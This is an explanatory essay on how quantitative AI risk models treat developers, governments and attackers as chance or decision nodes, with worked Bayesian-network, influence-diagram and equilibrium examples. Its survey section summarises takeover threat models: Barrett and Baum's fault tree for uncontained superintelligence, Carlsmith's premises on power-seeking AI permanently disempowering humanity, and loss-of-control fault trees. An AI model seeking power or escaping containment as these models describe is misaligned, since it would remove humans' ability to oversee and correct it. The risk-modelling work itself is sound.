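# Developers and governments as chance nodes or decision makers in AI risk models

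## What chance nodes and decision nodes are

Quantitative models of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually break a disaster into smaller events, give each event a probability and combine the probabilities into one figure. Engineers call this method probabilistic risk assessment and apply it to pumps, valves and relays. AI risk models include technical failures too, but they also include human decisions, such as whether a government regulates, whether the leading companies race each other to build the most capable system, and how much effort those companies put into safety.

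An AI risk model can represent developers as a chance node, whose probabilities the modeller supplies, or as a decision node, whose value an actor sets. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that leading developers race. Developers choose whether to race, taking into account their rivals, the law and sometimes published estimates of the risk. The 60% might be an outsider's forecast of that choice, like a forecast of rain, or an average over several situations in which the developers would behave quite differently. It is also unclear whether a legislator estimating the effect of a new law can leave the 60% unchanged. How to interpret and use the figure depends largely on which type of node the modeller chose.

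### A network of four chance nodes

Both terms come from a family of diagrams that starts with the Bayesian network. In a Bayesian network each node stands for an uncertain variable, and arrows run from a "parent" variable to the "children" whose probabilities depend on it. No route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point. Each node carries a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, give the standard definition: the probability of any complete set of values is the product of one entry from each table,

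$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i).$$

A small network with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Regulation is strict with probability 0.4 and lax with probability 0.6. Developers race with probability 0.3 under strict regulation and 0.8 under lax regulation. Safety effort is high or low, with probabilities that depend on both regulation and racing. The probability of catastrophe depends only on safety effort, and is 12% if effort is low and 2% if it is high.

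| Regulation | Racing | Probability of this combination | Probability of low safety effort | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.048 |
| Strict | No | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| Lax | Yes | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
| Lax | No | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.060 |

The last column sums to 0.568, the probability of low safety effort. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.568 × 0.12 + 0.432 × 0.02, or about 7.7%. The two racing rows sum to 0.60, the 60% in the opening example. That figure is the average of the two probabilities the modeller entered, 0.3 and 0.8, weighted by how likely strict regulation is.

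Governments and developers watch each other, so a modeller may want to add a second arrow from racing back to regulation, but the diagram can't contain loops. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter addresses the same problem with prices and quantities, which affect each other, by drawing a sequence over time in which this period's price affects the next period's quantity, and so on. A modeller can treat regulation and racing the same way, though this requires more nodes and more tables to fill in.

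### Observing a value and setting it

If an analyst learns that the developers are racing, the probability that regulation is strict falls from 0.4 to 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2, because racing is evidence about regulation in the network. The probability of low safety effort rises to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8, both because racing itself reduces effort and because regulation is probably lax. The probability of catastrophe rises to 10%.

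Forcing the developers to race is a different operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as a process that overrides whatever normally fixes a variable and leaves the mechanisms behind all the other variables alone. In the diagram, we delete the arrow into racing and set racing to "yes", written do(racing = yes). The probability of regulation stays at 0.4, because a forced race is no evidence about the law. The probability of low safety effort is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.70, and the probability of catastrophe is 9%.

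The same two calculations for developers who hold back give 4.2% for observing and 5.4% for intervening. Comparing racing worlds with non-racing worlds would suggest that ending the race lowers the risk by 5.8 percentage points, but stopping the race while leaving the law unchanged would lower it by only 3.6. The other 2.2 points are due to regulation, which affects both racing and safety effort.

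Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, give a general rule for computing the effect of setting a variable, which is to multiply the table entries but leave out the entry for that variable. They use the example of a garden sprinkler that people tend to run in dry seasons. A passer-by who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who has just switched it on cannot. In their policy example, a recession follows a tax rise, and the cause may be either the tax or the economic indicators that government experts consulted before raising it. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that observing a variable differs from setting it. The proof uses a minimal case in which a hidden common cause switches on two variables that have no arrow between them. Seeing one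 variable on makes it certain that the other is on, while forcing it on leaves the other's probability of being on equal to the common cause's original probability.

The rule works only if the arrows follow cause and effect, though a network can forecast well even if they don't. Shachter's example is a fuel tank, its gauge and a mission that needs a full tank. One network has arrows from the tank to the gauge and to the mission. Another has an arrow from the gauge to the tank. Both can represent the same probabilities, so they forecast equally well, but the second wrongly implies that pushing the needle to "full" would fill the tank.

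Regulation has no parents in the four-node network, so observing it and setting it give the same probabilities of catastrophe, 3.9% under strict regulation and 10.2% under lax regulation. These figures seem to answer the legislator's question, but they depend on the probabilities 0.3 and 0.8, which are assumptions about how developers would react to a law. A modeller can get such assumptions wrong in several ways.

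### Decision nodes, utility nodes and decision rules

*Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates influence diagrams to the mid-1970s. The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), first appeared in 1980 and was later reprinted in a journal. It presents them as a description that computers can process and lay people can read. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network for one decision maker, with two further kinds of node. A decision node is a variable that the decision maker controls. A utility node, which Shachter calls a value node, records how much the decision maker values an outcome. Arrows into a decision node show what the decision maker will know when choosing. Shachter points out that a decision node needs no probability table, because the analyst finds the choice that maximises expected utility.

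To make racing a decision node, we treat the leading developers for now as one company that sees the regulation before it chooses. Safety effort is also someone's decision, but we leave it as a chance node to keep the example small. We assume that the developer gains 6 units from racing, loses 5 to a fine if it races under strict regulation, and loses 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe in each row below follows from the earlier tables. The last column, which we use later, assumes that the government also loses 100 units in a catastrophe and loses 6 from running strict regulation.

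| Regulation | Developer | Probability of catastrophe | Developer's expected utility | Government's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Races | 6% | 6 − 5 − 6 = −5 | −6 − 6 = −12 |
| Strict | Holds back | 3% | −3 | −6 − 3 = −9 |
| Lax | Races | 11% | 6 − 11 = −5 | −11 |
| Lax | Holds back | 7% | −7 | −7 |

Under strict regulation the developer does better to hold back (−3 against −5), and under lax regulation it does better to race (−5 against −7). "Race if regulation is lax, otherwise hold back" is a decision rule, which specifies what an actor does, or with what probability, for each thing the actor may observe. Hammond and colleagues define a decision rule as a conditional probability table for the decision node. Once the analyst writes the rule into the node, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network again and the earlier arithmetic applies. A chance node and a decision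 node can therefore hold the same kind of table, but the entries come from different sources.

If the probability of strict regulation is 40%, this rule also yields a 60% probability of racing. The probability of catastrophe is 7.8%, nearly the same as the 7.7% in the chance-node version. But moving from lax to strict regulation now cuts the risk by 8 percentage points, from 11% to 3%, compared with 6.3 points in the chance-node version.

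A chance node can represent a deliberate choice made by someone other than the decision maker. Shachter gives the example of a screening test for a disease. For the patient, treatment after the test is a decision. For the health care provider deciding whether to offer the test, treatment is "someone else's choice" and therefore uncertain, so it is a chance node. By the same logic, a diagram drawn for the government would have regulation as its decision node and racing as a chance node. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) goes further and defines cause and effect relative to a set of decisions, so a modeler has to specify who can make which decisions before asking what causes what.

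### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is the choice that serves an actor best, given what the others do. The developer's rule above is a best response to a government that picks strict regulation 40% of the time. That model treats the government as a chance node, even though the government also makes choices. If the analyst gives the government its own decision node and utility node, the model becomes a multi-agent influence diagram, and the analyst needs a way to work out both choices together.

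The usual way is the Nash equilibrium, a list of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, describes this as a list that "counters" itself. He proved that at least one equilibrium exists in any game with finitely many players and options, provided that players may randomise. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest checking informally whether any player would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at the same time.

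The small example has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the first, the government regulates strictly and the developer races only under lax regulation. The government gets −9 and would get −11 if it relaxed the law, because the developer would then race. The developer gets −3 and would get −5 by racing. In the second, the developer races whatever the law is, and the government stays lax. The government gets −11 and would get −12 under strict regulation, which carries a penalty of 6 and would not stop the race. The developer gets −5 and would get −7 by holding back.

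Racing has probability 0 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other, and neither is close to 60%. The equilibrium with racing can arguably be discarded, because it depends on the developer's intention to race even under strict regulation, when the developer would actually prefer to hold back. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, explain a stricter standard that removes such empty threats, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to be in equilibrium in every self-contained later part of the game as well. A modeller who accepts that standard gets a single answer here, but one who doubts that governments recognise empty threats still has two.

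### Predicting, judging a policy and advising

People use models that include actors for at least three purposes, and a number that suits one may not suit another.

One use is to predict what the actors will do. Here 60% is a forecast, which can draw on any good evidence, including past behaviour, expert opinion and an analysis of incentives. Equilibrium is one possible source of evidence, with a mixed record. Holt and Roth report that behaviour quickly converges on the equilibrium in some laboratory games, but that equilibrium is a persistently poor predictor in others. They add that many military, legal and political conflicts happen only once, so the participants have no history from which to predict one another precisely. A race to build advanced AI may well happen only once too.

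Judging a policy requires comparing a world with it to a world without it. This comparison depends on what the actors would do in a world that may never occur, so a correct forecast of racing is not enough. Vonk and colleagues give an example about deterrence in which a state, equally likely to have strong or weak forces, sends an adversary either an explicit or a vague warning. In the equilibrium they examine, only a strong state sends the explicit warning, and the adversary attacks only a weak one. A state that has sent an explicit warning therefore has an expected utility of 1. If its allies force it to send explicit warnings whatever its strength, its expected utility is 0, because half the time it is weak and the adversary attacks anyway. Explicit warnings accompanied safety in the equilibrium because strong states sent them, not because the warnings prevented attacks. This calculation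 holds the adversary's decision rule fixed, but an adversary that knew about the allies' pressure might choose a different rule.

The remaining use is to advise one of the actors. Holt and Roth argue that advice to every player at once must be an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one player would gain by ignoring it. Someone advising a single actor doesn't need an equilibrium. They can leave everyone else as chance nodes and look for the best response to a set of probabilities, which is what an ordinary influence diagram is for.

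Besides those probabilities, a model needs the right arrows between its nodes. Shachter recalls a bidding model from 1956, used by companies for many years, which wrongly assumed that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about a contract's value from its competitors' bids. Winning an auction suggests that the other bidders thought the contract was worth less, and therefore that the winner bid too much. Analysts found the mistake in 1971, after oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast. The corrected model still treats the rivals' bids as uncertain quantities but links them to the contract's value.

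## How published AI risk models represent developers and governments

Most published models of AI risk treat human choices as uncertain quantities whose probabilities are set outside the model. They differ in whose choices they include and what those choices depend on. Current models go into most detail about attackers who misuse AI, and they often let attackers' behaviour vary with what the AI can do. They usually represent developers and governments with a single probability or a fixed assumption, or treat them as readers who might act on the results.

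### Early models of superintelligence and power-seeking AI

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for disasters caused by a superintelligence (an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects). A fault tree starts with the disaster and works down through the events that could produce it, using AND and OR gates to show how they combine. In this tree, a disaster requires six conditions to hold together, including that humans build an AI that can improve itself and that their attempts to contain it fail.

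Barrett and Baum attached decision nodes to the tree to represent interventions, such as review boards that could stop risky projects, or support for safety research. They describe decision variables as the result of "decisions informed by the model" and treat all other events as random. A decision node is therefore an option for someone who uses the model, such as a government or a funder. Most choices by developers are chance nodes. One is the event that a project creates a superintelligence with no containment, which could happen because the developers cannot contain it, doubt that containment would work, or want it to gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Another is the event that developers do not try to give it safe goals.

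Some of this behaviour depends on policy. Arrows run from the review boards to the node for uncontained superintelligence and to each type of AI project. The project types have separate arrows because boards might restrain large dedicated projects more than AI that emerges from existing networks. With numbers in its tables, the model would give the probability of uncontained superintelligence with and without boards. But nothing in the model affects the boards themselves. Barrett and Baum warn that boards could overlook secret projects, but no arrow makes secrecy more likely once boards exist. They also mention, again only in the text, that a race between projects could be a reason to launch early. They assigned no probabilities because they thought rigorous figures would take much more research.

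Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does have numbers. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones being true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
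| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The second premise concerns what developers and others stand to gain, which an influence diagram would put in utility nodes. The fifth includes whether people notice early accidents and fix the problem. Carlsmith discusses such warning signs and competition between developers at length, but the 40% assigned to the fifth premise is an average over all the ways people might respond.

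This makes the chain awkward to use for policy. If a law halved the probability of the fourth premise and nothing else changed, the product would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. But fewer visible accidents might leave governments less prepared for the remaining ones. If that raised the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 60%, the product would be 3.9%. The chain provides no way to choose between 40% and 60%, so someone has to make that judgment separately.

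The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project mapped the disagreements behind risk estimates as a network of linked hypotheses, using software that can also hold probabilities. In 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander published an interactive model built on Carlsmith's premises. Interactive models make it easier to see which disagreements matter, but an event is still a chance node even if the user can adjust its probability.

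### Attackers in SaferAI's cyber models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method developed at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The modeller chooses scenarios, splits each one into quantities, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators of AI capability, estimates how AI changes each quantity, and combines the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In simplified form, the calculation for each kind is

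$$\text{annual harm}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}.$$

The first two factors are attackers' choices about whether to take up this kind of attack and how often to try. The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities that an attacker completes each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

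The figures for a world without AI come from incident reports, law enforcement, security companies and similar sources, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They asked experts to imagine that attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and then to estimate each quantity. The experts had to consider whether AI would entice less sophisticated attackers to join in, so they reasoned about the attackers' incentives themselves. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and a written rationale, but only the numbers went into the model.

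In the Bayesian network that the researchers built from these answers, the benchmark score is a node without parents, and the number of attackers is a chance node that depends on it. That node's table contains expert forecasts of what attackers do at each level of AI capability. The table resembles a decision rule, but the network contains no utilities for working out how attackers would respond if, say, the penalties changed.

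Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while a quantity has no upper limit. Even so, the numbers representing attackers' choices are among the least certain in the model.

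In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the number of attackers in their method doesn't vary with the probability of success, although one would expect more people to attempt an attack that is more likely to work. For example, suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. A new defence that halves the success rate cuts this to $10 million if attackers carry on as before. If half of the groups give up, the damage falls to $5 million. If all of them instead double their attempts to make up for the lost income, it returns to $20 million.

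Defenders don't react to AI in these models either. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, and add that others could extend the models to include defence. This justification seems reasonable for a short forecast, but it is weaker for deciding which defences to buy, one of the main uses they propose. They also stress that criminals, defenders and the police constantly adapt to one another. Their example is the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data and now increasingly only steals it.

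Attackers can also change targets. The researchers built separate models for ransomware attacks on small and large companies, partly to find out whether AI helps criminals move up to bigger victims. The estimated number of attackers rose for small companies and hardly changed for large ones. The two models are not linked, so a group that switches from small to large companies is not automatically moved from one count to the other.

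Developers appear only in the researchers' assumption that attackers have complete access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they get around its safeguards or because they use a modified version of a model with downloadable weights. That is a sensible worst case for judging how dangerous a capability is, but the models then have no variable for a developer who restricts access or a government that orders it to. They also have no variable for racing between developers, which economists and others have studied with game models.

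Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They published the figures mainly so that other experts could identify the ones they disagree with.

### Misuse and regulation as steps towards an accident

In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Their framework leads an assessor from the features of an AI system, through a chain of causes, to harm in society. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework estimates the likelihood of a harmful scenario as

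$$P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse}).$$

The middle term is a human choice. It depends on whether the capability exists, but the formula has no separate term for the law, the developer's safeguards or the risk of getting caught. An assessor has to combine all of these into one estimate, for which Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands that span orders of magnitude to precise probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the framework requires assessors to document their assumptions. If an assessor has recorded which safeguards and laws they assumed, a later reader can at least check whether those still apply.

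Fault trees for loss of control over AI can include regulation as a component. Safety engineers call a safeguard a barrier and give it a "probability of failure on demand", the chance that it doesn't work when needed. If a dangerous situation arises with probability 20%, technical containment fails half of the time, and international rules fail 60% of the time, the probability of losing control along this path is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6%. This treats a government as a component with a known failure rate, which stays at 60% regardless of whether rival states are racing or a recent accident has led governments to enforce the rules.

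Modellers often enter a range for each probability and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random draws from the ranges. The spread of the results shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the output. It doesn't show how people would react, because a high probability of regulatory failure is drawn at random and not in response to other events. The spread can also be too narrow. If international rules appear on several branches of the tree and the simulation draws their failure rate separately for each branch, high draws on one branch tend to cancel low draws on another. In reality, the collapse of a treaty would raise the failure rate on all the branches at once. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, which they consider rarely justified.

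### Attack volume in a network for risk thresholds

Several AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise extra safeguards if a model crosses one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises these thresholds for relying on yes-or-no cut-offs and vague words such as "meaningful", and proposes using Bayesian networks to put probabilities on them. The paper's sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods so much that they outpace cyber defence, or so quickly that the threat landscape shifts dramatically.

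In the worked example, one node represents the increase in phishing attacks that AI makes possible, with four possible states. This is attackers' behaviour again, but the node's suggested parents include the availability of AI tools with offensive capabilities, which depends partly on what developers release, and the effectiveness of phishing detection, which depends partly on what defenders install. To fill in the node's table, a modeller therefore has to estimate how much phishing there would be under weak and strong detection. Among the current models discussed here, this comes closest to making an actor's behaviour depend on other people's choices.

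The numbers are meant to come from tests of AI systems, incident data, research and expert opinion. An expert's estimate is treated as a data set whose size reflects the expert's confidence, and it is then updated with field data. Historical data already reflect how people and organizations reacted at the time. For example, the FBI counted 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, a total that depends on the filters companies had installed and on which scams criminals found worthwhile given those filters.

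The paper suggests using such a network to answer questions like which defensive measure reduces risk the most. An analyst would have to set detection to "strong", as with racing earlier, rather than enter it as an observation. Companies under heavy attack may have bought the best detection, so observing strong detection could also be evidence of heavy attack.

Even the correct calculation includes only reactions that the network represents with an arrow. Better detection can reduce phishing in this network, but a rise in phishing can't then lead companies to improve their detection, because the network can't contain loops. The network also leaves out what governments and developers choose to do after a threshold is crossed. *Toward Risk Thresholds* proposes that crossing a threshold should lead to decisions such as halting development or restricting deployment. The network would give the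 probability of crossing the threshold, but the harm that follows depends on whether the developer actually stops.

### The models compared

| Model | Human choices it includes | How it represents them | Source of the numbers | What the choices respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Developers' projects, containment and safety efforts; interventions such as review boards | Chance nodes for developers, decision nodes for interventions | None assigned | Developers respond to interventions; interventions respond to nothing |
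| Carlsmith | Incentives to deploy; correction after accidents | Premises in a chain, equivalent to chance nodes | Carlsmith's judgement | Earlier premises being true |
| Murray and colleagues (cyber models) | Number of attackers; attempts per attacker | Chance nodes | Incident data, human experts and simulated experts | The AI's benchmark score |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Misuse of a capability | A conditional probability, in broad bands | Assessors' judgement | The capability existing |
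| *Toward Risk Thresholds* | Volume of AI-enabled phishing | Chance node | Tests, incident data, research and experts | Available AI tools; phishing detection |

The only decision nodes in the table are Barrett and Baum's, and none of the models derives a choice from an actor's own utilities. Most of them make some behaviour conditional on something else, usually a technical fact about AI and seldom a law or another actor's decision.

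### Why modellers leave reactions out

The modellers know that people react, but they leave the reactions out partly because asking experts about them takes so much work. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and a rationale for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them after a discussion. Murray and colleagues put the work at up to a month of part-time effort for a single model. Separate estimates for weak and strong defences would raise each expert's total to 100, and separate estimates for strict and lax regulation would double it again to 200.

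If every parent has two possible values, each added parent also doubles the number of rows in a node's table, from 32 with five parents to 64 with six. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible correlations grows too, since five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, while ten parameters form 45. They report that workshop participants doubted whether extra detail is worth having when the data are so poor, since it can make a model look more accurate than it is.

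Murray and colleagues at SaferAI considered methods that represent change over time, including Markov models, in which a system moves between states with given probabilities, and stochastic Petri nets, which can track several processes at once. Both methods need many states and parameters that people rarely observe. The researchers chose a static Bayesian network as the pragmatic option for a one-year forecast with scarce data, and because they wanted a structure that others could read and reproduce. *Toward Risk Thresholds* gives similar reasons for choosing Bayesian networks, which can combine different kinds of evidence and let a reader trace an estimate back to its causes.

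These are good reasons to start with a simple model, but they don't show that the missing reactions are small. SaferAI's one-year horizon helps, because laws and large security programmes often take longer, but an attacker can change tactics within days. Jackson and colleagues describe attacks that last for days or weeks as a constant game of cat and mouse between attacker and defender, in addition to both sides changing their practices from month to month.

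They say it is technically feasible to model such dynamics, and name three ways to do it. A modeller can give each variable a separate node for each period, as Shachter did with prices and quantities, add response functions that specify what defenders do when attacks change, or include explicit feedback between attack and defence. A standard Bayesian network needs an extension to contain a feedback loop. All three methods add parameters and uncertainty. If a response function comes from another round of expert estimates, the model has a more detailed forecast of defenders' behaviour but still no account of what defenders want.

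The workshop paper's alternatives are agent-based models, which simulate many separate actors and their interactions, and static models that modellers update often. Frequent updates work for monitoring because new data will reflect what attackers and defenders have done since the last update. They don't help a government choose between two laws before passing either. Workshop participants also worried that the field has too few resources to keep its models up to date.

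Jackson and colleagues list fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams, and report no consensus about which structure suits which kind of AI risk. With an influence diagram, a modeller would at least have to specify whose decision is under study, but the ordinary version has only one decision maker, so everyone else would still be a chance node. The participants increasingly expected the field to need several models, partly because different questions need different structures. For example, a model used to find out whether an AI system has crossed a threshold needs a clear boundary, while one used to compare mitigations needs to represent how each mitigation reduces risk.

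Another reason to use several models is to compare their results. Jackson and colleagues argue that confidence should increase when models with different assumptions give similar estimates. They add that models may give different estimates of the total damage and still rank the same intervention best, which would be a good sign. This argument is persuasive if the models differ in the assumption that matters. If a fault tree, an event tree and a Bayesian network all hold the number of attackers fixed when defences improve, they may well rank the defences in the same order and all be wrong for the same reason.

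## Influence diagrams with several decision makers

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to several decision makers by giving each actor its own decision and utility nodes. A modeller can then work out the actors' choices from what they want and know, instead of asking experts to forecast those choices.

### Nodes, decision rules and equilibrium

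In Koller and Milch's main example, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks the view. She decides whether to poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree is sick but not why, and decides whether to call a tree doctor, who would make it less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether a doctor came but can't observe the tree's health.

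The tree's sickness and its death are chance nodes. Each decision node belongs to one actor, and the arrows into it, called information edges, again show what that actor knows when choosing. Bob's decision has an arrow from "tree sick" but none from "poison tree", so his choice can depend on the sickness but not directly on the poisoning. Each utility node also belongs to one actor, has no children, and assigns a number to every combination of its parents' values. An actor can have several utility nodes, for example one for the view and one for the cost of the patio, and the actor's total utility is their sum.

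As with a single decision maker, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network once every decision has a decision rule. If $\sigma$ stands for the full set of rules, the joint distribution is

$$P^{\sigma}(v)=\prod_{\text{chance, utility nodes } V}P(v\mid \text{parents of }V)\;\prod_{\text{decision nodes } D}\sigma_D(d\mid \text{parents of }D).$$

The modeller supplies the first product and the actors supply the second. This distribution determines each actor's expected utility, written $EU_a(\sigma)$ for actor $a$. The rules form a Nash equilibrium if, for every actor $a$ and every alternative $\sigma'_a$,

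$$EU_a(\sigma)\ \ge\ EU_a(\sigma'_a,\sigma_{-a}),$$

where $\sigma_{-a}$ stands for everyone else's rules.

Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that players can randomise over whole plans. Actors in these diagrams randomise separately at each decision, so the proof doesn't automatically apply. Hammond and colleagues show that an equilibrium still exists if every actor remembers its earlier choices and everything it knew when making them, and that a somewhat weaker condition is also enough. A company whose safety and product teams don't share information might not meet this condition, in which case a modeller could treat the teams as separate actors.

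### Which decisions depend on which

To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice needs to know how likely Bob is to call a doctor when he sees a sick tree. Koller and Milch say her decision strategically relies on his. In general, decision $D$ relies on decision $D'$ if changing the rule at $D'$, and nothing else, can make a rule that was optimal at $D$ stop being optimal. Bob's decision doesn't rely on Alice's poisoning decision, because he can see that the tree is sick, and a sick tree is equally likely to die whatever made it sick.

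A modeller can test for strategic relevance from the arrows alone. To find out whether $D$ relies on $D'$, we add an imaginary parent to $D'$ that stands for its decision rule. We then treat $D$ and everything its actor sees as known, and check whether information can travel from the imaginary parent to any of the actor's utility nodes that $D$ can affect. A known node blocks information travelling along a chain of arrows or out from a common cause. Where two arrows point into the same node, information gets through only if that node, or a node downstream of it, is known.

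If no information gets through, $D$ doesn't rely on $D'$, whatever the probabilities and utilities. If some does, $D$ relies on $D'$ for at least one set of probabilities and utilities. The modeller can therefore run the test before eliciting these numbers.

A decision maker who sees another actor's choice may still need to know the rule behind it. In a simple card game, one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and an opponent sees the bet but not the card. The opponent needs to know the player's betting rule to infer anything definite about the card from the bet. A regulator who sees a company release an AI model, but not the company's internal test results, has the same problem. The release is reassuring if the company only releases models that pass, but uninformative if it releases them regardless of the results.

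The relevance graph has one node per decision and an arrow wherever one decision relies on another. (Koller and Milch point the arrow at the decision being relied on, while Hammond and colleagues point it the other way.) Decisions that rely on each other in a circle have to be solved together as a group. The groups never form a circle, so the modeller can start with a group that relies on no other and work backwards. In the tree example, we find Bob's rule first, then Alice's rule for the patio and finally her rule for poisoning.

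Solving an influence diagram in parts can save a lot of computation. Koller and Milch describe landowners along a new road who each choose one of three types of building and care about what their neighbours build. With only four landowners, the standard table of all non-random strategies has more than $10^{27}$ entries. But in the relevance graph, the landowners form pairs on opposite sides of the road. Koller and Milch solved one pair at a time and found an equilibrium for 34 landowners in about an hour and 21 minutes. Hammond and colleagues add that a diagram can show more separable parts than the corresponding game tree, so subgame perfection can rule out more empty threats.

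### Decision rules as nodes

A multi-agent influence diagram shows what each actor knows, but not what would make an actor adopt a different decision rule. For example, Bob might stop calling tree doctors if they doubled their fees, but no arrow in the diagram represents that change.

Hammond and colleagues add these missing arrows in what they call a mechanised game. Every node in the original diagram gets an extra parent, which holds the node's table for a chance or utility node and the decision rule for a decision node. Arrows run into each decision rule from the tables and other rules relevant to choosing it, which a version of the relevance test can identify. The modeller also specifies how actors choose their rules. Modellers usually assume that each rule is a best response to the others, but the framework also allows for actors who settle for a good enough rule.

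These arrows violate a standard assumption about causal models, that the mechanisms are independent and changing one leaves the others unchanged. The first calculation of a forced race relied on this assumption when it removed the arrow into racing and kept all the other tables. In a game, raising the fine for racing changes a table of utilities, which may change the developers' decision rule.

Decision rules can also depend on each other in a loop, although the events in the diagram can't. A government may choose its rule in response to a developer's, while the developer chooses its rule in response to the government's. Such a loop may have no solution, one or several. Each solution, or equilibrium, fills in all the decision rules and produces its own Bayesian network, so a game with three equilibria has three networks and may give three different probabilities of racing. The modeller can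 report the range, check whether a conclusion holds in every equilibrium, or give each equilibrium a probability, in which case the answer again depends partly on probabilities that the modeller supplies.

### Interventions before and after adaptation

When the arrows follow cause and effect, Hammond and colleagues call the diagram a causal game, and analysts can use it to answer questions about interventions. The answer depends on whether the actors know about the intervention when they choose their rules. They can revise their rules in response to an intervention before adaptation (called "pre-policy" in the literature), but they keep their existing rules under an intervention after adaptation ("post-policy") because they don't know about it.

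In one example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, knowing only whether the worker went to university. The worker gains 5 from being hired, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

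The game has three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, no workers go to university and the firm hires them all, which gives workers an expected utility of 5. In the second, half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go, and the firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others, which gives workers 4 on average. In the third, all workers go because the firm would probably reject anyone without a degree, and they get 3.5.

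| Question | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|
| The worker is seen to have gone to university | 3.5 or 4 |
| The worker has to go, and the firm doesn't know (after adaptation) | Between −1.5 and 3.5 |
| The worker has to go, and the firm knows (before adaptation) | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of all workers, and the firm knows (before adaptation) | 4.25 |

The wide range in the second row comes from the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university. In that equilibrium the firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything, including rejecting them all. Hammond and colleagues list only the two ends of the range, but every value in between is possible too. If the firm knows that everyone has to go to university, it learns nothing from a degree and hires everyone, since half the workers are hard-working.

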